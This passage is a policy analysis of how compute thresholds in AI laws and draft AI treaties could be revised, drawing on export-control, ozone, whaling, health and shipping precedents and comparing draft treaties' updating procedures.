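| 8 to 12.5 weighted teraflops | December 2015 | September 2016 | 9 months |
| 29 to 70 weighted teraflops | December 2021 | March 2023 | 15 months |

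Much of the delay was domestic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) put many of the other changes agreed in 2009 into effect in September 2010, but held back the computer limit until the president had reported to Congress. He did so on 7 February 2011, and the change then had to wait another 60 days. An AI treaty could be delayed in the same way, even after a prompt international decision, if each party had to pass a domestic rule.

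Such delays were tolerable for the computer limit because the members expected their choice of 70 weighted teraflops to allow for a few years' growth before another adjustment. A late increase meant that some exporters had to apply for licences they should not have needed. If governments were late in lowering a training ceiling, developers could lawfully carry out dangerous runs in the meantime.

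The United States has sometimes raised its thresholds before other countries agreed to do so. In 1993 it raised its threshold under a supercomputer export agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500. In January 2002 the United States raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, eleven months before Wassenaar members agreed to that figure. State Department officials told GAO that acting first might make consensus harder to reach on other controls.

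Consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement became much harder to reach after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because any member can block a change. Members kept making smaller revisions but could not agree on controls for several new technologies, including quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. Britain, France, Japan, Canada and others therefore put similar controls into their national laws. The United States followed in September 2024 and exempted many exports to countries with equivalent rules. In September 2025 the European Commission added such items to the European Union's common list without waiting for Wassenaar members to agree.

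These parallel controls kept the lists current among governments that already trusted one another. They worked because only a few countries make the equipment, and those countries could agree without Russia. Like-minded parties to an AI treaty could also tighten their own limits while the full membership was deadlocked. But their rivals could keep training under the old limits, which would defeat much of the purpose of a treaty between the United States and China.

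### Updating powers in AI laws

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first threshold for training computation in force anywhere came from President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order required the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. A president can issue or revoke such an order quickly, and President Trump revoked this one on his first day in office in January 2025, so the updating power lasted less than fifteen months.

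The European Union's threshold is harder to remove and should be fairly easy to revise. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to keep the 10^25 figure up to date and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons to change it. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a type of regulation it adopts under powers from the legislature.

Before adopting the act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. A majority of all the Parliament's members, or a qualified majority in the Council, can stop the change. If neither institution objects, the new figure takes effect. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

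The Commission can also compensate for an outdated threshold by deciding that a particular model poses systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such a decision by alerting the Commission to a model, and it advises the Commission's AI Office on classifying models. But the panel cannot change the general threshold, and the Commission does not have to follow its advice.

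In April 2026, nearly two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold was still 10^25, and the headline of Bertuzzi's article that month called it outdated. The Commission may have had good reasons to wait, since it had limited experience of applying the rules and a higher figure would have freed some developers from duties they had only just begun to meet. But Article 51 sets no deadline for the Commission to review the threshold, so it can leave the figure unchanged without explaining why.

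California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change these definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have let a state agency set the computing threshold from 2027.

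New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also set a threshold of 10^26 operations but covered only models whose training computation cost more than $100 million. For models distilled from a larger one, the cost threshold was $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The legislature also wrote the computing threshold into the statute, so changing it would ordinarily take another act.

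A cost condition automatically raises a computing threshold as computing gets cheaper. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price of computing then falls by 30% a year. After two years, $100 million would buy about 2 × 10^26 operations, so a developer could train a model of that size without being covered. This suits a reporting duty meant to focus on the biggest spenders. In a treaty that banned dangerous training runs, it would raise the computing limit every year while better algorithms were making smaller runs more capable.

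| Law | Computing threshold | Who can change it | Fixed date for a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | 10^26 | Commerce Secretary | None, but regular updates |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | None |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 | Legislature | Every year from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 10^26, with a cost condition | Legislature | None |

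The Commission has no deadline for using its power to change its threshold, and California's officials, who do have a deadline, lack that power. An AI treaty could combine the power and the deadline by requiring a standing body to decide on the threshold every year and publish its reasons, even if it leaves the figure unchanged. The history of the American export rules suggests that this body should also have to report whether the metric still works. Between 1995 and 2002, officials raised the MTOPS limit six times after experts had told them that MTOPS measured the wrong thing.

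## What makes an update legitimate for states that did not agree to it?

A standing body that set a treaty's compute threshold every year would eventually overrule a member government. Suppose a country joins a treaty that bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP because its companies can work comfortably below that limit. Two years later the body lowers the limit to 10^24, and the country's leading developer has to cancel a model. The parliament that approved the original limit never saw the new one. Lawyers have traditionally held that a treaty binds a state because the state consented to it, so the government could object that the body had no authority to make law for it.

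The usual answer is that the state consented to the procedure when it joined the treaty. Bodansky (1999), in *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, calls this general consent and distinguishes it from specific consent to a particular rule. He compares the two to the ways a state can accept a court's jurisdiction, either for a single dispute or for future disputes in general. A state that has accepted jurisdiction in general can't refuse a judgment because it lost. Bodansky sees nothing in international law that prevents states from agreeing to be bound by majority vote, but they seldom do. He cites the lawyer Louis Henkin, who called the known instances "highly exceptional and limited".

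### Who consented, and to what

General consent justifies an update less well to a country's own citizens than to other governments. Bodansky notes that where silence counts as acceptance, the executive ordinarily decides whether to object, so a new standard can take effect without the legislature's explicit consent. The legislature approved the procedure when it approved the treaty, but that may have been decades earlier, and its members could hardly have foreseen the standards that would result.

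A failure to update can also depart from what states agreed to. A country may have given up its own large training runs because the treaty would stop a rival from building a model that could design pathogens. If better algorithms then make such a model possible with half the computation, and the ceiling stays at 10^25 operations, the country still forgoes large training runs but no longer gets the protection it was promised. A government that vetoes a lower ceiling therefore changes the bargain for other states, as a majority does when it lowers the ceiling over a minority's objections.

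Jutta Brunnée, in *COPing with Consent* (2002), traces the authority of treaty conferences less to formal consent than to how they make decisions. On her account, their decisions can influence governments even without formal legal force, if the governments have taken part in a process they consider legitimate. This fits the ozone treaty well, since the same officials meet every year and have learned to trust the panels. It is less reassuring for an AI treaty in its first years, when a government might argue its case, lose, and have to stop a billion-dollar training run on the judgment of a body with no track record.

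Helfer (2008), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, asks when binding unwilling states leaves every state better off. Rules that bind without consent can reach countries that would have stayed outside a treaty, but those countries may also be quicker to break them. Helfer finds that in some fields each state does best by complying whatever the others do, and he concludes that in those fields such rules improve both participation and compliance. In other fields, states still have an incentive to defect. A training ceiling probably belongs with the second group, because a government that expects its rivals to comply has more to gain from a secret training run. A vote could set the ceiling, but the treaty would still depend on inspectors to catch violations.

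Requiring every state's consent may not protect weaker states. Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, examined competition law, climate change and terrorist financing to see whether international law was moving away from consent. He found that the law itself remained largely consensual, but that it was increasingly sidelined by informal and unilateral arrangements, in which consent matters less and hierarchy is often pronounced. The American chip rules of October 2022 are a unilateral arrangement, since the countries that wanted the chips had no vote on the rules. If one veto could freeze an AI treaty's ceiling, the countries that make advanced chips might enforce a lower ceiling by refusing to sell them. A small country would then have less influence than it would in a body that could outvote it.

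### How far the original consent stretches

The Institut de Droit International's *Quinzième Commission* (2023) observes that the powers of treaty conferences vary and follow no single standard, so a government must read the particular treaty to know what it has accepted. Wiersema (2013), in *The New International Law-Makers*, proposes two tests for decisions that conferences take by consensus: how much consent the decision required and received, and how closely it relates to the parties' underlying obligations. A new allocation of ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, is closely tied to the duty to reduce them, which every party has already accepted.

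The second test roughly ranks changes to an AI treaty by how far they depart from what the parties accepted. If the text says that the ceiling will fall as algorithms improve, a cut from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP carries out the original promise. Counting computation used to generate synthetic data departs a little from that promise, but a government that had agreed to limit training could hardly claim to be surprised. A limit on inference, or a new purpose for the treaty, would go well beyond what the parties had accepted.

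Small changes can also add up. Three tenfold cuts would lower the ceiling from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP, which a small cluster could reach. Each cut might be well within the body's powers, but a treaty that once restricted a handful of companies would now restrict university laboratories. A government could fairly say that it had accepted the procedure for each cut but not the combined result.

The treaty could limit the total change between review conferences, but too narrow a limit would soon stop the updates. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, a body allowed to cut the ceiling by at most a factor of ten will reach that limit in about two years. A limit of a factor of a thousand would last five years if the annual factor stayed at or below 4. But it would also let the body lower the ceiling to 10^22 without asking the parties again, so the negotiators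 would have to decide at the start whether they could accept that figure.

As with the ozone controls, states' original consent to the treaty supports tightening the limits more strongly than loosening them. Parties that joined to prevent superintelligence have not agreed to let, say, seven experts raise the ceiling because those experts trust a new safety method. The negotiators could require a larger majority to raise the ceiling than to lower it, although governments that expected the limits to prove too strict would bargain hard against that.

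### Why an American court refused to enforce an update

Even when an international decision binds a state, the state's own courts might not enforce it. A clear example is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that the parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed to phase out in developed countries by 2005. The Protocol allowed exemptions for "critical uses", and the parties were to decide each year which uses qualified and how much production those uses needed.

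The United States requested about 10,000 tonnes for 2005, to cover sixteen uses. Two expert groups reviewed the requests, but the parties deadlocked in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following March. They granted the United States 8,942 tonnes. Companies could produce or import 7,659 tonnes of that and would take the rest from existing stocks. The parties also said that each country should take account of its stocks and allow only what users could not feasibly avoid.

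The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule that authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued, arguing that the agency should have subtracted existing stocks, which seemed to be at least as large as the whole American exemption, and reserved them for critical uses. It also complained that the agency had not checked whether users could manage with less. The agency replied that it had kept to the agreed tonnages and that the rest of the parties' decisions were merely "hortatory", meaning non-binding encouragement.

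NRDC lost because the court held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act", the American statute that implements the Protocol. Federal courts therefore could not enforce the decisions, and the EPA's rule would have been lawful even if it contradicted them.

The court worried mainly about delegation. If the decisions were law, Congress had either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. To avoid deciding whether the Constitution forbids this, the judges read the Protocol as "an ongoing international political commitment", for governments to enforce through negotiation. They imagined that the United States had signed a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and that the three countries' representatives had later agreed on a speed limit of 45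 miles per hour. The court thought nobody would say that the later agreement had changed American law.

The agency had described the decisions as agreements on how to interpret the Protocol. The court answered that the Protocol contained no details of the exemption to interpret, only an "agreement to agree", and that the later decisions supplied those details. The judges also noted that the parties had since met to decide the exemptions for 2006 and had neither rebuked the United States nor begun the Protocol's non-compliance procedure.

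The ruling is narrow. Both sides accepted that the exemption decisions were not among the Protocol's binding adjustments. Congress had included adjustments in its definition of the Protocol, which gave them a status in American law that the exemption decisions lacked. The court did not say whether Congress could constitutionally accept future adjustments in advance. In a separate opinion, Judge Harry Edwards stressed that the holding was limited and left open whether American courts must follow the rulings of international tribunals.

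Congress had also been more cautious about methyl bromide than its general definition suggests. It told the agency to follow the Protocol's phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter. If the parties had tightened the schedule in 1999, the agency would have had to keep to the old one. If a legislature did the same with a compute ceiling, its companies would stay under the original ceiling even after the treaty's was lowered.

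*NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, questioned whether the decisions of international organisations are only political commitments. It noted that other commentators had focused mostly on the constitutional argument. For an AI treaty, though, the judgment's practical lesson concerns how Congress words the implementing law.

Suppose the treaty body lowered the ceiling from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP and an American developer then planned a run of 5 × 10^24. If American law contained only the old figure, the run would be legal at home but would breach the United States' obligation to the other parties. If the law banned runs above the ceiling "as the treaty body may change it", the developer would probably bring the constitutional challenge that the court avoided in 2006. Congress could reduce that risk by authorising a federal agency to adopt each new figure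 as a regulation. American officials would then make the law, within limits set by Congress, and courts could review it in the usual way.

That takes time, and the agency might refuse. The treaty could give each country, say, 60 days to issue domestic rules, and require it to show before joining that its officials have the power to meet that deadline. China would have good reason to insist on this, since the public 2006 judgment shows how an American agency could depart from a decision of the parties without breaking American law.

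Private groups would also find it harder to enforce a compute ceiling in court. NRDC could sue over the EPA's rule only because experts had estimated that it raised each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer by between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000. With nearly half a million members, the group could expect two to four of them to develop the disease because of the rule. Nobody could produce comparable figures for one unlawful training run, so a court might never decide whether the run broke the law.

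### Opting out of the whaling moratorium

A treaty can let states opt out of updates they oppose. The International Whaling Commission, in which every party to the 1946 whaling convention has a vote, can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority. A government that objects within 90 days is not bound by the change. Its objection also gives the other governments at least 90 more days to object, so they can learn which competitors have opted out before accepting the limit themselves.

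In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan did the same after the United States threatened its access to fishing in American waters, so pressure from one powerful state did much to secure its consent. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

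Norway's opt-out from the whaling ban kept it in the treaty and left the ban in force for the others. Norway's catch was small enough for many whale populations to recover anyway. An AI treaty could also work despite an objector whose developers were far behind, but not if the objector had the strongest developers. One dangerous model might harm every country, whereas Norwegian whaling does not stop whales from recovering in the Antarctic. The extra period for objections would then probably lead to more of them, since an objection by the United States would give China a reason to object as well.

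Japan stopped commercial whaling but continued to catch whales under the convention's exception for scientific research. Australia challenged the Antarctic programme before the International Court of Justice, which ruled against Japan in 2014 by twelve votes to four. The court found that Japan's permits were not for purposes of scientific research, so the moratorium applied to those catches. The moratorium bound Japan, unlike the resolutions that the court declined to treat as agreed interpretations. Japan had voted against the moratorium, but the convention allowed a majority to adopt it, and Japan had withdrawn its objection.

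Still, the court said that the parties have a duty to cooperate with the commission and should give due regard to its recommendations, including those in the resolutions to consider methods that do not kill whales. Similarly, a government that voted against an AI body's guidance on counting FLOP would be unwise to ignore it altogether. But if the drafters want a new figure to bind the states that voted against it, they must expressly give the body the power to change the figure.

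Japan left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The right to leave supports the claim that members still consent, but leaving over one update hurts the other members as well as the state that leaves. If the parties to an AI treaty cut off chip supplies to any country that left, fewer countries would leave, but staying would be weaker evidence of consent.

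### Health rules and ship emissions in 2025

Governments have recently resisted tacit acceptance on much larger matters than ship design. The International Health Regulations are WHO's binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks. WHO's members adopted amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, including a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments would bind every country that did not reject them by 19 July 2025, ten months after formal notice.

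The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations the day before the deadline for doing so. President Biden's officials had taken part in the negotiations, but President Trump had returned to office in January 2025 and begun to withdraw the country from WHO. His administration complained that WHO had developed the amendments without adequate public input, that their wording was vague and that they would expand WHO's role in emergencies. It also pointed out that they would have bound the United States despite its withdrawal. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the amendments respected national sovereignty and gave WHO no power to order lockdowns. They took effect for most other countries in September 2025.

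The procedure worked as intended, since a government that did not want the new rules could reject them without holding up other governments. But Congress did not vote on the amendments, either when American negotiators accepted them or when the next administration rejected them. The ten-month period was long enough for an election to change the American position. For an AI treaty, a period that long would give newly elected governments a say, but if the computation needed for a dangerous capability fell by a factor of 3 a year, it would drop by 60% before the update took effect.

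In shipping, states resisted an update before it could be adopted. In April 2025 an IMO committee voted 63 to 16 to approve draft amendments to the main treaty on pollution from ships. The amendments would set an emissions standard for fuel and charge large ships that missed it up to $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide above a set level. The committee met again in October to consider adopting them. The Trump administration called the plan a global carbon tax and threatened its supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and other penalties. On 17 October the committee voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to adjourn for a year, delaying a decision until at least October 2026.

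Part of the dispute was about tacit acceptance. Under the usual procedure, as under SOLAS, the amendments would take effect unless enough parties objected. The United States wanted explicit acceptance, which the pollution treaty lets the committee choose when it adopts an amendment. Two-thirds of the parties, whose fleets together make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, must then accept the amendment. States with big fleets could then block the change by doing nothing, whereas under tacit acceptance they would have to object openly before a deadline.

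Each side had a reasonable point. Governments had agreed to tacit acceptance decades earlier, and the treaty did not confine it to uncontroversial changes. But they had mostly used it for technical standards, and a finance ministry would expect a worldwide charge that raises billions of dollars to need its approval. Opponents might well have fought the charge under any procedure, but tacit acceptance made the adoption vote more important because governments could no longer count on slow ratification to delay a measure they disliked.

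The threats also make it hard to tell why governments voted to adjourn. Some may have doubted the plan, and others may have feared losing access to American ports. An AI treaty would face the same problem, since governments that depend on American or Chinese chips could hardly vote as freely as the rules allow. A secret ballot would protect them from retaliation, but it would also keep their citizens from learning how they voted.

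### What could make experts acceptable

States may distrust an expert body even when they accept its legal authority. Its members may have interests of their own, may come mainly from rich countries, or may present political decisions as scientific ones. Each of these problems needs its own remedy, and the remedies all slow the body down, though by different amounts.

Most qualified members of an AI body would have worked for the companies that the treaty restricts. A member with shares in one company might favour a ceiling that allows that company's next model but not its competitor's. The body could require members to publish their employment, investments and research funding, and to stand aside from decisions that affect those interests. This might take a few weeks at appointment but would delay later decisions very little. But if half of the members had to stand aside from a decision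 on pre-training, the rest might know too little about the subject. A former employee who has sold their shares may be more useful than an academic who has never seen a frontier training run.

Poorer countries have long complained that supposedly technical standards are written by others. Bodansky reports the same criticism of the International Organization for Standardization, where large companies and delegations from industrialised countries have a strong position. Such standards can have legal effects even when they are only recommendations. Trade law presumes that a national rule equivalent to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's recommended food standards is lawful, but requires scientific evidence to support a stricter one. A country may therefore be constrained by standards that none of its experts helped to write.

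Reserving seats for each region would give poorer countries some influence over an AI body, especially if the treaty funded staff and access to computing. An expert from Kenya or Bangladesh might point out that a lower reporting threshold would burden a national language project that rich countries had not considered. Filling the seats could take months when candidates are few or governments disagree over them. The body could avoid most of that delay if its rules let it act with a seat vacant, but the region without a member would then have grounds to dispute the decision.

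Value judgements are harder to remove. Scientists can estimate how much exposure to a chemical gives a person a one-in-a-million chance of cancer, but the choice of one in a million is public policy, as the lawyer David Wirth argues in a passage that Bodansky quotes. An AI body might estimate a 2% chance that models trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could help a novice make a pathogen. Whether 2% is too high depends on how valuable those models are to medicine and business, and on how much risk a society will accept. A country that hopes AI will make up for a shortage of doctors may answer differently from one with enough doctors.

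The whaling convention requires catch limits to rest on scientific findings, so supporters of the whaling commission's moratorium had to defend it as conservation, and critics could attack it for lack of scientific support. Bodansky observes that science would be irrelevant if the real reason for the moratorium were a moral belief that whaling is wrong. Many supporters probably held that belief, but they could not openly argue from it under the convention. Similarly, a treaty that let an AI body consider only technical evidence would encourage governments to present their economic and military preferences as technical findings.

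The treaty could reduce the problem by having governments decide how much risk they accept and letting experts translate that into a compute ceiling. The two roles would still overlap, because experts can't yet estimate such risks precisely and would have to choose how cautious to be. They could publish their reasons, including any minority view and the assumptions that most affected the ceiling. Outsiders could then see whether a lower ceiling came from new evidence or from greater caution. Some test results would still have to stay secret.

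In *Legitimacy*, a later handbook chapter, Bodansky treats expertise and effectiveness as one possible basis for an institution's authority, alongside democracy and alongside participation and transparency. The remedies draw on all of these, and the table gives rough estimates of how much time they would take.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Members who stand to gain from a decision | A few weeks at appointment, little afterwards |
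| Regional seats | Few experts from poorer countries | Months to fill a seat, little for each decision if the body can act without it |
| Published reasons and a period for comment | Hidden value judgements | About two months for each decision |
| Political veto | Experts who overrule governments | 30 days if that is the deadline |
| Political approval at an annual meeting | Experts who overrule governments | Six months on average |
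| Expiry date | A hasty decision that stays in force | None at first, then a vote at each renewal |

The political vote would cause the most delay. Two months for reasons and comments, followed by a 30-day veto period, would delay a new ceiling by about three months. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it would fall by 24% in that time. If governments instead had to approve the ceiling at their next annual meeting, the delay would average eight months, and the computation needed would fall by 52%. The body could allow for either delay by setting a lower ceiling at the start, but a longer delay would require it to restrict more lawful research in the meantime.

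A veto gives governments less control than an approval vote, because those that want to stop a decision have to organise quickly. Small delegations would struggle to read a technical report and consult their capitals in 30 days. The treaty could allow more time for ordinary revisions and keep the 30-day period for emergencies. In an emergency, the new limit would apply at once and lapse after a few months unless governments renewed it.

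An expiry date makes an emergency power easier for governments to accept, because a mistake would not bind them for long. It also gives developers a reason to wait. If a lower ceiling lapsed after six months, a company could spend that time preparing its data and code, then begin the prohibited run on the day the old limit returned. Inspectors would have six months to study the danger, and governments that wanted to keep the lower ceiling would have to win a vote before it lapsed.

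## What do draft AI treaties propose, and who could do the updating?

Two of the published draft AI treaties let an official acting alone change a compute threshold in an emergency, but the change expires after thirty days. Other drafts rely on annual conferences, national testing institutes or rules built into chips. No state has signed any of them, so they can be judged only by their wording.

### Five ways to revise a threshold

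*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the earliest of the five drafts compared here. It bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and requires states to regulate those above 10^21. A conference of the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, and the draft states that dangerous systems will need less computation over time. But it doesn't specify how the conference would decide, or whether a decision would bind a state that disagreed. An international agency would eventually adjust both thresholds, and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. The parties promise only to negotiate the agency's creation.

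Miotti's draft prohibits developing, possessing or using systems above the threshold. If the parties cut it from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, every model in between would become illegal to keep, including models that hospitals and companies already relied on. Scher and colleagues' draft restricts only new training, so existing models would stay in use after a cut. If alarm about an existing model prompted the cut, Miotti's rule would remove that model, whereas theirs would only prevent the next one. But governments would resist cuts more strongly under Miotti's rule, because each cut would outlaw working products.

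Article XIV of the *If Anyone Builds It* model treaty makes technical terms easier to change than the main text. The technical secretariat can change definitions and methods if a majority of the executive council agrees. Amending the articles requires a third of the parties to support considering the proposal, and then every party to accept it. If the council recommends an amendment, it counts as approved unless any party rejects it within 90 days, so the treaty doesn't have to wait for slow parliaments. The parties also hold a review conference every three years.

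Scher and colleagues leave amendments to far fewer governments. An amendment takes effect when the executive council, at first only the United States and China, agrees by consensus, so two governments could rewrite the treaty for everyone else. The council must send its proposals to the other parties with an explanation, and those parties may recommend amendments of their own but have no vote. All parties may attend a review conference every three years, an interval that may need to be shorter according to the commentary, but the text gives the conference no power to change anything.

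*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count computation. They could also add other metrics. Developers above the threshold would face audits, and governments would have to pause a model's development only if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. An outdated threshold would therefore do less damage than in a treaty that bans everything above it. The proposal includes no initial figure and no rule for resolving disagreements between the institutes.

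The fifth approach would build the rules into the hardware. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" describes AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can report what the chip is doing or block prohibited work. Governments could then change many rules by approving a software update. They would still need to agree on which chips must carry the processor and how large a cluster of chips without it may be. Software couldn't stop a country with its own chip factories from leaving the processor out, so Aarne and Petrie expect governments to renegotiate these thresholds continuously.

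| Draft | Who revises the threshold | Who can block a revision | Regular meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Conference of the parties, later an agency | Not stated | At least yearly |
| *If Anyone Builds It* model treaty | Secretariat, with a majority of the council | Half of the council | Yearly, with a review every three years |
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body | The United States or China | Review every three years |
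| Scholefield and colleagues | National AI safety institutes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Aarne and Petrie | Governments, by negotiation | Any state that can make its own chips | Continuous talks |

### Lowering the ceiling under the Scher draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for its technical body to test new models so that it can tell when thresholds need revising. Suppose the body finds that a model trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the ceiling of 10^24, can do much of an AI researcher's work. The director-general, who heads the body, could decide that waiting would be a security risk and lower the ceiling to 3 × 10^23 the same day. Runs above the new ceiling that were already under way would have to stop.

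If the United States and China both approve the change within thirty days, it stays. If China refuses, the old ceiling returns on day 31.

The draft doesn't say whether China could use its veto before the thirty days are over. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says that emergency changes last "up to thirty days", which could support either reading. The draft also doesn't forbid the director-general from issuing the same order again on day 31, so repeated orders could keep an emergency change in force indefinitely.

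China's refusal would also matter less than it seems, because runs above 10^22 FLOP still need the consent of both countries' inspectors. After the old ceiling returned, the Americans could keep the lower one in force without winning a vote, by refusing every run above 3 × 10^23. China might respond by refusing American runs, and soon nobody would be training anything above 10^22. This would be a fairly safe failure for a treaty meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, though it would also stop the harmless training that the draft is supposed to permit.

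Inspectors cannot stop runs below 10^22 FLOP. If a new method made a run of 8 × 10^21 FLOP dangerous, the director-general could use the emergency power to lower both the monitoring threshold and the size of cluster that may operate unmonitored. But those changes would lapse after thirty days if either government refused to approve them, and neither government could then use its inspectors to stop runs below 10^22 FLOP.

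Thirty days may be too short for an order to register smaller clusters to work. The draft gives governments 120 days after the treaty enters into force to locate their larger clusters and move them into monitored facilities. Smaller clusters are more numerous and easier to hide, so the order would probably expire before most governments had found them.

### Raising it

The emergency power is not limited to lowering the ceiling. If a country outside the treaty seemed close to building a dangerous model, the director-general might argue that the parties needed a stronger one to defend themselves, and raise the ceiling for thirty days. In that time, 10,000 H100 chips at full speed could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 26 times the old limit. At a third of full speed, they could still perform more than eight times the limit. The new model would still exist after the ceiling fell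 back. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run, so neither government could do this alone. The drafters could remove the danger by allowing the emergency power only to lower the ceiling.

An ordinary increase in the ceiling is much harder. Suppose American companies develop a safety method, and the technical body finds it convincing and proposes raising the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. If the United States approves and China vetoes, the ceiling stays where it is. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to resist short-term pressure to relax its limits. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after researchers had spent years solving problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). An American official, however, might see the veto as Chinese control over the American economy.

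The draft's exceptions for activities judged safe could relieve some of this pressure, because they can cover runs above 10^24 FLOP. An exception stands unless a council member vetoes it. A single large project could therefore go ahead without the two governments agreeing on a new ceiling for everyone, though its developer would still need the inspectors' approval.

More council members would make every change harder. If each member has an independent 80% chance of approving a necessary cut, a council of two will approve it unanimously 64% of the time, but a council of five only 33%. Scher and colleagues would let other powerful states join the council, but want few governments to have a say over changes so that the treaty can respond quickly. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that any system in which every member has a veto will tolerate as much risk as its most risk-tolerant member does.

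They also describe a different default, in which the rules in the chips would expire after perhaps three months and the chips would lock unless all the approving governments had signed an update. A disagreement would then halt AI computing, whereas under the Scher draft it would preserve the old ceiling. Every government would have a strong reason to agree, but any one of them could also withhold its signature to extract concessions from the others. A government that had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign, leaving its rivals' chips locked while its own kept working.

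To prevent that, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of the governments extend the current rules. But if only the United States and China were voting, a majority would require both, and the extension would fail whenever they disagreed. If one signature were enough, a government that preferred the old rules could extend them indefinitely. It might approve stricter rules in public and secretly sign an extension for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the signing device could be built to record everything a government had approved and to prevent it from signing two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

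### Should tightening be easier than loosening?

The main argument for making the ceiling on training computation easier to lower than to raise is that some advances come without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. After another such advance, a developer could use 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model that had previously needed 10^24. Developers would lose some weeks of training if the director-general lowered the ceiling by mistake, but if it stayed too high, someone might train a model that nobody could recall.

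Dangerous models would probably be rare, however, so most alarms might be false. Suppose that 2% of the models the body tests are dangerous, and that its tests flag 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the tests would flag 18 dangerous and 49 harmless ones, so almost three-quarters of the alarms would be false. The tests are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities is likely to be safe, but one which does well is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer difficult questions about biology and still be unable to guide a novice through making a weapon.

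Even at that rate of error, a thirty-day cut after each alarm might be worthwhile, because experts could repeat the tests and lift the cut. But if each false alarm permanently divided the ceiling by three, three of them would lower it from 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the Scher draft, one government could then veto every attempt to restore it. A government would have less reason to allow an increase the more the low ceiling hurt its rivals.

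Aarne and Petrie consider the opposite arrangement, in which rules can only become more permissive. Users could accept such a system without fearing that a later update would impose abusive restrictions. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it would often be unreasonable, since governments may want to start with loose rules and add restrictions as evidence appears. They think it could work after a serious accident, if governments agreed that advanced AI was dangerous but did not know how dangerous. The first rules would ban almost all computing above a moderate number of FLOP, and governments would add exceptions as they found particular uses safe. But nobody could lower the original limit once algorithmic progress had made it too high.

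A ceiling that is easy to lower and hard to raise also gives governments a reason to leave. Under the Scher draft, a state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later appears to be developing superintelligence, the other parties may act against it, including by sabotage and military strikes. These terms might keep a small country in the treaty, but nobody could count on forcing the United States or China to dismantle its data centres. Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions failed to stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

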